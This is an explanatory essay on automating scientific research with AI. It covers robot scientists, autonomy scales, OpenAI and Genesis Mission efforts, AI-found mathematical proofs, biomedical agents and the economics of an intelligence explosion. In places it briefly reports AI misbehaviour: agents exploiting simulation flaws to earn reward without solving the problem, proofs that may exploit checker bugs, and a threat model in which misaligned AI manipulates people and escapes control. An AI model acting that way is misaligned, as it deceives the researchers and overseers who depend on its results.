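# Automating science with AI: the case for and against

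## What it means to automate science, and who is trying

Automated science is research in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do the steps that human scientists used to do, from choosing hypotheses to interpreting results. Ross King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the idea to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s that inferred molecular structures from laboratory measurements, and to BACON, a later program that rediscovered known scientific laws from tables of numbers. Both programs worked on data people gave them, and neither could run an experiment. Companies and governments are now paying for systems that do far more of the work.

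A society can bring AI into science in two ways. It can build tools, such as programs that predict the shape of a protein or find relevant papers, and leave scientists to decide what to ask and what to believe. Or it can build systems that do research on their own, so that people set a goal and later receive findings. Autonomous research, the approach in dispute, could achieve more than tools because human attention would no longer limit the pace. It is also more dangerous, for much the same reason.

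### Adam and the yeast genes

Research runs in a loop. A researcher asks a question, proposes a hypothesis to answer it, tests the hypothesis by experiment, interprets the result, and revises their beliefs, which usually raises the next question. The first machine to complete this loop and produce new knowledge was Adam, a "robot scientist" that King's group commissioned at Aberystwyth University at the end of 2005. Adam was a room-sized set of laboratory equipment (a freezer, incubators, robotic arms, and liquid-handling devices) controlled by reasoning software.

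People chose the question that Adam investigated. Biologists knew of enzymes in baker's yeast, proteins that drive particular chemical reactions, for which nobody had found the gene. In *The Automation of Science*, King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) set Adam to find these genes. They first wrote out what was known of yeast metabolism as a logical model covering about 1,200 genes and 800 chemical compounds. The software could then search the model for reactions that had a known enzyme but no listed gene.

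Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, King's account for general readers, follows one such enzyme, 2-aminoadipate transaminase, through the rest of the loop. Adam searched its database for other organisms in which the gene was known and found one in the brown rat. It then compared the rat protein with the proteins that yeast genes encode and found three similar ones. Similar sequences suggest a common ancestor, and often a common function, so Adam had three hypotheses, one for each yeast gene.

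Adam tested each hypothesis by checking a prediction. If a gene encodes the enzyme, a yeast strain without that gene should grow differently when fed chemicals involved in the enzyme's reaction. Adam took strains lacking the relevant gene from its freezer and grew them with and without those chemicals, next to ordinary yeast for comparison. King's group also gave Adam a rule for choosing experiments by cost. Each hypothesis had a probability, and each possible experiment had a cost, the price of its chemicals. The software looked for the series of experiments with the lowest expected cost of eliminating all hypotheses but one. Finding the best series is computationally very hard, so Adam used an approximation, which still did better than always running the cheapest experiment.

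Interpreting the results was the difficult part. Adam could not detect genes or enzymes directly, so it measured how much light passed through each culture and turned the measurements into growth curves. The differences between curves were small, because biologists had already found the genes whose loss has an obvious effect, and Adam used statistical learning methods to tell real differences from noise. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the last step, in which the findings go back into the model of metabolism and the cycle can start again.

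Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve had no earlier evidence and passed the usual test of statistical significance. Of the other eight, six already had good support in the literature, which Adam's incomplete database had missed, one fell short of significance, and one was probably wrong. Sparkes and colleagues explain that in this last case Adam had concluded that a certain gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and the results of tests with 11 compounds were consistent with this. But the gene is also involved in regulating metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern, and Adam's model could not represent that kind of regulation. More experiments of the same sort would not have helped, because a machine of this design can correct a wrong answer only if its model can represent the right one.

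In considering how much of this was Adam's own work, King and colleagues took up the objection of Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on computing, that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do. They granted that the knowledge Adam produced was "of a modest kind", though not trivial. They also tested the three genes for 2-aminoadipate transaminase by hand, using purified proteins, and confirmed all three. Adam could run unattended for a few days, but its makers advised keeping a technician nearby. Two years after publication, King knew of no outside group that had tried to reproduce the results.

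### Four kinds of system

Much of the argument about AI in science is confused because people use one name for very different machines. King distinguishes four kinds, and the table summarizes his definitions, with "research agent" replacing his term "agentic scientific system". An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and choosing its own actions.

| Kind of system | What it does | What people still do | Example |
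|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | Single tasks on request, such as literature search, coding or data analysis | Direct the research closely and join the pieces together | A chatbot that summarises papers |
| Research agent | Plans and carries out a computational study over many steps | Usually set the objective; run any physical experiments | Google's Co-Scientist |
| Self-driving laboratory | Picks, runs and analyses physical experiments, each in the light of earlier results | Fix the objective and the range of experiments allowed | Eve |
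| AI scientist | Joins hypothesis, experiment, interpretation and revision in one loop | Depends on the degree of autonomy | Adam |

A system's name is a poor guide to its category. The AI Scientist, a program from the company Sakana, takes a machine-learning idea through coding and analysis to a written paper, but King still classes it as a research agent because it works entirely on a computer.

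Eve, Adam's successor, shows why a self-driving laboratory is not yet an AI scientist. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, built it to look for medicines against neglected tropical diseases. Eve tests a random part of a chemical library, repeats the tests on whatever seems to work, and then fits a mathematical function that predicts a compound's activity from its structure. It uses the function to choose the next 64 compounds, favouring those with high predicted activity and those about which the prediction is most uncertain. That is an efficient search. At no point, though, does Eve need an explanation of why a compound works. (Its best result, that an experimental cancer drug strongly inhibits an enzyme of a malaria parasite, came out of Eve's plainer screening modes and not from this learning cycle.)

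King also grades autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 2, a system links several tasks, but people still step in to choose and approve. At level 3, it closes the loop by itself, within a question and a set of experiments fixed by people, which describes Adam fairly well. At level 4, it runs a research programme inside a broad field. At level 5, it finds its own important problems and invents new concepts and methods. The scale measures independence, not quality, so a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces worthless work. King judges that no existing system has the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

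The philosopher Petr Jedlička draws the lines a little differently in *Quo Vadis?* (2026). He puts specialised programs, such as protein predictors, in a class of their own and places assistants and agents on a continuum. Assistants react to requests, agents take on longer tasks with more independence, and several current products do some of both. This matters for the choice between tools and autonomous researchers, because a laboratory that stops checking each step of its assistant's work has moved some way towards automated science, even if nobody there decided to.

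### The aim in its fullest form

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described the far end of the continuum in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). He called it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that can do every human task needed to speed up science and technology. It might be one system or many specialised ones working together, with some writing papers, some criticising designs and some managing the rest. A collection of systems that could do all of research and engineering but nothing else would qualify.

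Karnofsky singles out this ability because he sees human minds as the bottleneck of innovation. Computers already help with research, but the number of people who can have ideas grows slowly. PASTA systems could be copied and could work on making better PASTA systems, so ideas would lead to more researchers, who would produce more ideas.

From this, Karnofsky concluded that scientific and technological progress could explode and quickly lead to a radically unfamiliar world, and that it could also produce technology capable of wiping out humanity, such as engineered diseases or robot armies. People might use such weapons for their own purposes. Or the AI systems might have acquired their own objectives in training, without their designers noticing, and might manipulate people into serving them. Misalignment is the usual term for this mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what the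 people responsible for it intend. The outcomes he feared fall under existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Both sides start from the premise that machines take over all of research, not just the convenient parts. Someone who doubts that PASTA is possible therefore has less reason to expect the explosion or to fear the worst of the dangers.

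### Who is trying

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI promised an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and in *Research acceleration* (2026) it says it has met that goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. This research is on AI itself, which brings OpenAI close to the loop in Karnofsky's argument. OpenAI calls its end goal recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

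OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research staff were running 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. That figure measures running time, not results. The company also reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. The intern would be somewhere near level 2 on King's scale.

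OpenAI justifies the project partly as a way to make access to advanced intelligence cheaper and partly on safety grounds, since an automated researcher could also work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and on defences against dangerous AI. But the company admits that it does not know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in an essay the same weekend, calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asking for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

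The Genesis Mission in the United States is probably the largest declared effort by a government. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), President Donald Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register, compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models in one platform, and to create agents that test hypotheses and automate research. It also requires the department to review which national laboratories have robotic facilities that AI could direct. McKenzie reported for the American Institute of Physics that, at the launch, the department said it wanted to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

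An executive order cannot create money, as the Institute for Law & AI pointed out, and funding for the Genesis Mission has arrived in stages. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reported a first $320 million in December 2025, most of it for national laboratories. By June 2026 the programme had drawn more than 5,000 proposals, a record for the Department of Energy, and a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). In July, Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reported that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion and that there were 278 projects. Outside partners had pledged more than $800 million by then, according to the department's page *The Genesis Mission* (2025). A further round in October brought the first year's total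 to 297 projects.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists 12 larger awards from that round, worth $159 million together, under the label "Super Intelligence". The projects include a simulation of a fusion device, a bigger database of RNA structures and software for designing enzymes. By King's definitions, most of these are tools. The closest to an autonomous system is a shared platform, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, that is meant to design and run particle accelerators by itself. The Genesis Mission's budget is therefore a poor measure of the United States' commitment to autonomous research.

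The Genesis Mission's future is not secure either. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that Darío Gil, the official in charge, had been pressing Congress for more money for months by the mission's first anniversary. Gil also wants a law that would let the programme outlast the current administration. In an interview with Zhang (2026) for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, he disputed reports that his office is diverting money from other research to pay for Genesis.

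Companies with autonomous laboratories tend to describe their aims more modestly. At Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm, robots directed by AI have replaced the laboratory benches. According to Riddle (2026), in *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, the builders say their goal is to relieve researchers of their most laborious and time-consuming tasks. But Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, was most struck by the first laboratory notebook entry that the AI model wrote. Scientists use notebooks to record what they did and often how they interpreted it, so writing an entry is a somewhat different kind of task from moving liquids between plates.

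Some academic researchers aim higher. The goal of the Nobel Turing Challenge is to develop AI systems that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. King thinks progress is ahead of schedule, though he is not a neutral judge, since he has spent more than two decades building such machines.

If these efforts succeed, most of the benefit would come from faster discovery, which would lead to longer lives and better defences against disease and attack. Faster discovery would also cause much of the harm, because scientific knowledge is often dual use, meaning that it can serve both good and harmful ends. A method for designing medicines, for example, can also help someone design a poison. Misaligned AI systems might escape control. People might also fight over whose values should guide automated research, and science could suffer if errors multiply faster than anyone can catch them. A society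 can recover from some of these harms but not from an existential catastrophe, so the case for or against automating science depends heavily on how likely such a catastrophe is.

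## What AI research systems have achieved so far

AI systems have done their best research in mathematics, where they have settled several famous open problems and a computer can confirm the answers. They have achieved less in laboratory science. They have proposed drugs and mechanisms that held up in cell cultures, but people chose the problems and did nearly all of the physical work.

### How a computer checks a proof

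Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which can take experts months, and they still miss errors. Formal proof is a stricter standard that requires checking every step of an argument against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. There are usually far too many steps for a person to check, so mathematicians use software, most often Lean. They write the theorem and the argument in Lean's language, and a small core of the program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. They can also draw on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

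The kernel checks every proof by the same rules, whoever wrote it, so someone who distrusts an AI system can still trust a theorem it proved.

Writing formal proofs used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Hales, the model wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. It translated a known proof rather than discovering a new one. The model followed a 1995 account of that proof, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics.

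A proof checked in Lean can also establish less than it seems to. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London advises readers to ask whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. The formal statement is easy to get wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for all natural numbers is false, because a = b = c = 0 is a solution.

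OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems, but in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Three papers without Lean code were retracted because of a sign error. A valid formal proof also does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of an OpenAI result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not match the written argument.

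Kernel bugs are a smaller but real worry. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding them during 2026. Developers responded by writing more independent checkers, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. Breitner wrote one that has been proved unable to accept a false theorem.

### The Riemann hypothesis and other proofs

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, all of the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Mathematicians have assumed the hypothesis is true in thousands of published results.

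On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

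Alpöge and Claude both contributed a good deal to a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The argument builds on Stepanov's method, which proved a related hypothesis for curves over finite fields by using polynomials that vanish many times at the same point. Repeated vanishing has no obvious meaning for ordinary whole numbers. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, which carry functions from one group of symmetries to another. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

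In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Konstantin Kakaes judges that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent results, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and a prose version ran past 250,000 pages. Nobody can explain the proof from beginning to end. The proof was therefore a collaboration rather than autonomous research, although Claude supplied the central idea.

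Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem (the Riemann hypothesis is one) would be solved by the end of the year.

Most of OpenAI's October results needed much less help and came from a single prompt, according to Torres. OpenAI's models also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it keeps the zeros out of a certain strip but doesn't place them all on one line. Experts have worked through the proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

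Theoretical computer science has moved just as fast. Multiplying two large n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers, is a basic operation in computing. Decades of work had reduced the number of steps from about n³ to about n^2.37, and many researchers thought the limit was n². In October, OpenAI released a method that needs about n^2.25 steps, which outside researchers then proved independently. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), a second OpenAI paper showed that no method can do better, so the AI's results contradict what many researchers expected.

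A research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The conjecture concerns how much quantum computers can gain on problems without special structure. It implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary one. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof checker Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had read and understood it. Because people can follow the proof, other mathematicians can reuse its ideas as well as the result.

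The correctness of the main theorems is no longer a serious reason to doubt what AI systems can do in mathematics, but not everyone welcomes the pace. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) fear that a rush to formalize everything would do lasting damage, and new AI results in cryptography have raised security concerns.

### Co-Scientist and Robin

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. To find out whether a drug works, researchers have to give it to cells, then usually to animals, and finally to patients.

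A scientist gives Google's Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language. Some agents then propose hypotheses from the literature, others criticise them, and others improve the ones that rank highest in a tournament of simulated debates. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues tried the system on three biomedical problems in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025).

Researchers first asked the AI system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists reviewed the suggestions, and laboratory tests showed that some of the chosen drugs inhibited leukaemia cells at doses doctors could plausibly use. Researchers then asked the system for new drug targets in liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to liver failure. In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan and colleagues (2025) tested drugs against three suggested targets on small lab-grown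 pieces of liver tissue. Drugs against two of the three reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. That is a good success rate for early drug research, but three targets is a very small sample.

The third problem tested Co-Scientist against a known answer. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had discovered, but not yet published, that certain virus-like pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by taking tails from different viruses. Co-Scientist put the same explanation at the top of its list within two days. The achievement is smaller than it first appeared. Penadés said in *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (Le Page, 2025) that the pieces of the answer were already in print and that the system had put them together. That is still useful, since scientists often fail to connect what they have read.

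Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Robin, an AI system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. It suggested a laboratory test and a list of drugs to try. People ran the test, and Robin analysed the results. It then requested another experiment to find out why one compound worked, and proposed a second round of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

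Ghareeb and colleagues credit Robin with all of the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses in the main text of their paper. People carried out the experiments. The confirmed finding is that ripasudil made cultured cells take up more debris, which is far from showing that it can save anyone's sight. Robin also did not choose the disease. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that people have specified the problem, provided the data and defined success in both drug discovery and materials science.

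### Papers from the AI Scientist

Sakana's AI Scientist does machine learning research, which needs no laboratory because the experiments are computer programs. In *The AI Scientist* (2024), Lu and colleagues gave the system a broad topic and some working code. It turned its own ideas into finished papers and graded them with an automated reviewer, at a cost of about $15 a paper.

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test by Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 42% of the system's experiments failed because of coding errors. The system also labelled well-established ideas as new. This is a serious fault because the system produces papers cheaply, and journals and preprint servers already struggle to handle the number of submissions they receive.

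*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of the system that no longer needed starting code from people. The team submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One, which reported that a proposed training method did not help, scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. Reviewers accept weaker papers at workshops than at the main conference, and people had picked the three submissions from a larger set. The experiment showed that a machine can write a paper that passes for modest human work. It is poor evidence that the machine can discover anything important, since reviewers judge a manuscript without repeating the research.

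### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced what looked like a larger-scale discovery. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). The team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude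 on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Both accounts could be true, since two groups that search similar DNA data can find the same thing independently, as human groups often do. Even then, the discovery would be weaker evidence of what AI can do, because people found the enzyme system first and the amount of human guidance is still disputed. A full public log of the agents' instructions and searches would help settle that dispute. Scientists still need to test experimentally whether the enzyme system does anything useful.

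### A test on ordinary research work

Famous successes are a biased sample because companies announce what worked. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, instead gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks, so those benchmarks evidently don't measure something that matters in practice. The models did best on a more routine job, analysing a data centre, where two Claude models matched a contractor.

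When Epoch AI tested models on research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings were important. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This is a particular problem for automated science, because a system that cannot recognise better work than its own will have difficulty improving without human help. Epoch AI tested only the kind of research it does itself, and its employees graded the models against in-house standards that an outsider might also fail to meet. Even so, the result is consistent with OpenAI's experience that its agents often need human help with longer tasks.

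### The argument that current agents are unsuited to discovery

Bisht and colleagues argue that such failures come from how developers build agents, and that larger models or better software around them will not be enough to fix them. They limit the claim to the natural sciences and accept that AI is already useful as a collaborator.

Their first concern is that AI systems draw researchers towards problems with plenty of data and an easy measure of success, because the systems need a number to optimise. For instance, a system searching for better battery materials can maximise how well a material conducts ions, but it does not decide whether conductivity currently matters more than cost or ease of manufacture.

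The second is missing knowledge. Language models learn from published papers, which leave out most failed experiments and much of the practical skill of laboratory work. Experienced chemists know which recipes rarely work and which measurements look too clean, but they seldom write this down. Failed experiments can be useful training data. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose reaction conditions better than experienced chemists did.

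A third problem is that training models towards answers people prefer tends to make their answers more alike. Bisht and colleagues tested for this with 12 leading models from four companies. Each model read 102 papers in materials science and biology and proposed hypotheses that would extend them. The team then scored how similar the proposals were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For the materials papers, proposals from the same model scored 0.72 and proposals from different companies' models scored 0.64. By another measure, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6.

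A laboratory that consults several AI systems may therefore get much less variety than it expects. But the experiment compared models only with one another, not with human scientists, who might also propose similar extensions of the same paper. It also does not show that training on people's preferences caused the similarity. Bisht and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with that explanation.

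The evidence on reasoning is more worrying. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs, and they revised a belief after evidence against it in only 26% of cases. The underlying model explained far more of the variation in success than the software built around it.

Defenders of AI scientists can reply that people are biased and stubborn too. Bisht and colleagues answer that the fair comparison is with science as a whole, where rivals criticise and repeat each other's work. If AI systems all reason in the same way, a second system will not correct the first one's errors. This is a strong reply, but it applies only where AI systems check each other's work.

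Their claim that greater scale cannot fix these problems is less well supported. The paper appeared in May 2026, and models have improved a great deal since then. The argument about similar ideas is also hard to reconcile with results in mathematics, where the same general-purpose models have since found new ideas. Perhaps a narrow range of ideas does little harm when a system can test a great many of them with little effort.

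Bisht and colleagues nevertheless think that autonomous AI scientists are worth pursuing. A shortage of expert judgement can limit the pace of science. Human scientists also avoid long, risky projects because their careers depend on steady results, a pressure that AI systems don't face. Bisht and colleagues recommend training on failed experiments, using scientific simulations to check a model's reasoning, and giving each system an explicit record of its beliefs that it must update as results come in. They also recommend that AI systems publicly register every hypothesis before testing it. These changes would take years of work by laboratories, journals and AI companies, so they are arguing for building a different kind of system rather than giving current ones more responsibility.

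### Why mathematics is ahead of biology

The main reason is how long it takes to find out that an idea is wrong. In mathematics, a proof assistant can accept a step or return a detailed error message within seconds. A standard calculation of whether a new material would be stable takes hours and gives only an estimate, and trying to make the material can take months.

When proofs can be checked quickly, an AI system can try thousands of arguments on a problem, discard the failures and build on whatever passes. During training, developers can reward it for correct proofs without paying an expert to read each one. Every failed attempt also leaves a record to learn from, and the published literature in chemistry and biology lacks such records of failure.

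Certainty matters as much as speed. A proof that passes the checks needs no further testing, whereas an experiment can give the expected result for the wrong reason. The robot scientist Adam probably made this kind of mistake about one yeast gene. In medicine the uncertainty lasts much longer, because a drug that works in cells may fail in people.

In materials science, the gap between predicting materials and making them is already wide. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and other researchers had independently made 736 of them by the time of publication. Simulations can fill part of the gap, but they are often crude. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that agents are particularly good at finding flaws in simulations that earn a reward without solving the real problem.

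Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect very uneven progress, with the fastest advances in fields where a computer can check the answer. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence about what AI can do in those fields, which include algorithm design and much of AI research itself, but much weaker evidence about how soon AI will find a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

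## How automation could speed up discovery, and what would hold it back

The case for an explosion of progress rests on a feedback loop. A company could add AI researchers as fast as it could add computers to run them, and some of them could find ways to make more and better AI researchers, which could then do the same.

Karnofsky built his idea of PASTA, AI that can do every human task needed to speed up science and technology, around this loop. PASTA systems could copy themselves, even for a single job, and run at different speeds. They might also edit their own workings to become better at research. But Karnofsky thinks an explosion could happen without such editing, and without AI that is cleverer than people, as long as the systems are as good as people at making more PASTA systems.

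Karnofsky thinks computers have not set off an explosion so far because people still do some of the necessary steps, and progress has to wait for them. The word "every" in his definition matters because a system that does 95% of the work might have a much smaller effect than one that does all of it.

### What extra researchers add

Economists describe the link between researchers and progress with an idea production function. A common version is:

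g = a × R^λ × A^(−β)

- g is the growth rate of knowledge, for example 0.02 for 2% a year.
- A is the existing stock of knowledge. Economists usually measure it indirectly, by how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.
- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- a is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) is the return on extra effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, doubling them achieves less, for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work.
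- β (beta) is the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort always gives the same growth rate. If β is above 0, the same effort gives slower growth as knowledge accumulates.

When β is above 0, a fixed number of researchers cannot keep growth steady. As knowledge accumulates, A^(−β) shrinks and g falls. To hold g constant, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so research effort has to grow β/λ times as fast as knowledge. If λ is 1, β is 3 and knowledge grows by 1.5% a year, research effort has to grow by 4.5% a year, doubling about every 15 years.

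Early growth models in effect set β to 0. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones pointed out that this did not fit the facts, because the number of scientists and engineers in the United States had increased several-fold without any lasting rise in economic growth.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb measured research productivity by dividing a field's rate of progress by its number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. In their best-known case, computer chips, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in agriculture and medicine. Across the United States economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while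 research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, or more than 5% a year.

The decline per unit of progress is much gentler in some fields than in others. If λ is 1, the estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply a β of about 3 for the whole economy but only about 0.2 for chips. Chip researchers became less productive every year, but they also made enormous progress, so each improvement made the next only slightly harder.

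These figures show that research productivity fell, but they don't show why. Perhaps researchers found the easy ideas first, in which case AI systems will face the same difficulty. Another explanation is that scientists now have to learn more before they can add anything new. That would be less of a problem for AI, because a developer trains a model once and every copy starts with the same knowledge.

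The value of β determines whether a single large increase in researchers would have a lasting effect. Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and research effort suddenly rises tenfold. Knowledge grows ten times faster at first. But by the time it has doubled, new ideas are eight times harder to find (2³ = 8), and growth has slowed to 1.25 times its original rate. For an explosion, research effort has to keep growing very quickly, which the feedback loop is supposed to make happen.

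### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or even months. They think a century's worth of new technology will probably arrive within a decade. To illustrate the speed, they imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into a decade, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb.

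Global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster. AI adds little to total research effort today, so its growth makes little difference. Once AI labour rivals human labour, they argue, the total will grow at close to the AI rate.

The estimated rate of AI progress is based on trends up to early 2025. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 3 each year. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after the main training, such as teaching models to use tools, added roughly another factor of 3. With all three combined, the best models improved as if their training computing power were growing more than 30-fold a year.

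The idea production function gives a rough check on the claim. If knowledge would otherwise grow by 1.5% a year for a century, with λ at 1 and β at 3, fitting the same growth into ten years would take, on average, about 200 times today's research effort. That seems impossible with human researchers alone. But if AI labour grew 500 times faster than 4% a year, or about twentyfold every year, it would go from matching the number of human researchers to 200 times that number in less than two years.

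A lower λ would make the task harder, and there is some reason to expect one, because copies of a model tend to have similar ideas. In the experiment by Bisht and colleagues, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas. If research effort as a whole worked like that, λ would be about 0.46. With λ at 0.5, and β lowered to fit the same historical record, a century of progress in a decade would take about 1,400 times today's effort instead of 200. If AI labour grew twentyfold a year, that sevenfold increase would add only about eight months.

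The calculation leaves out a lot. Nobody knows how many human researchers a given amount of computing will replace, and growth rates this high cannot last long without far more chips and electricity. But the bigger weakness in the case for an explosion is probably that research also needs things extra minds can't supply.

### The part of research that stays slow

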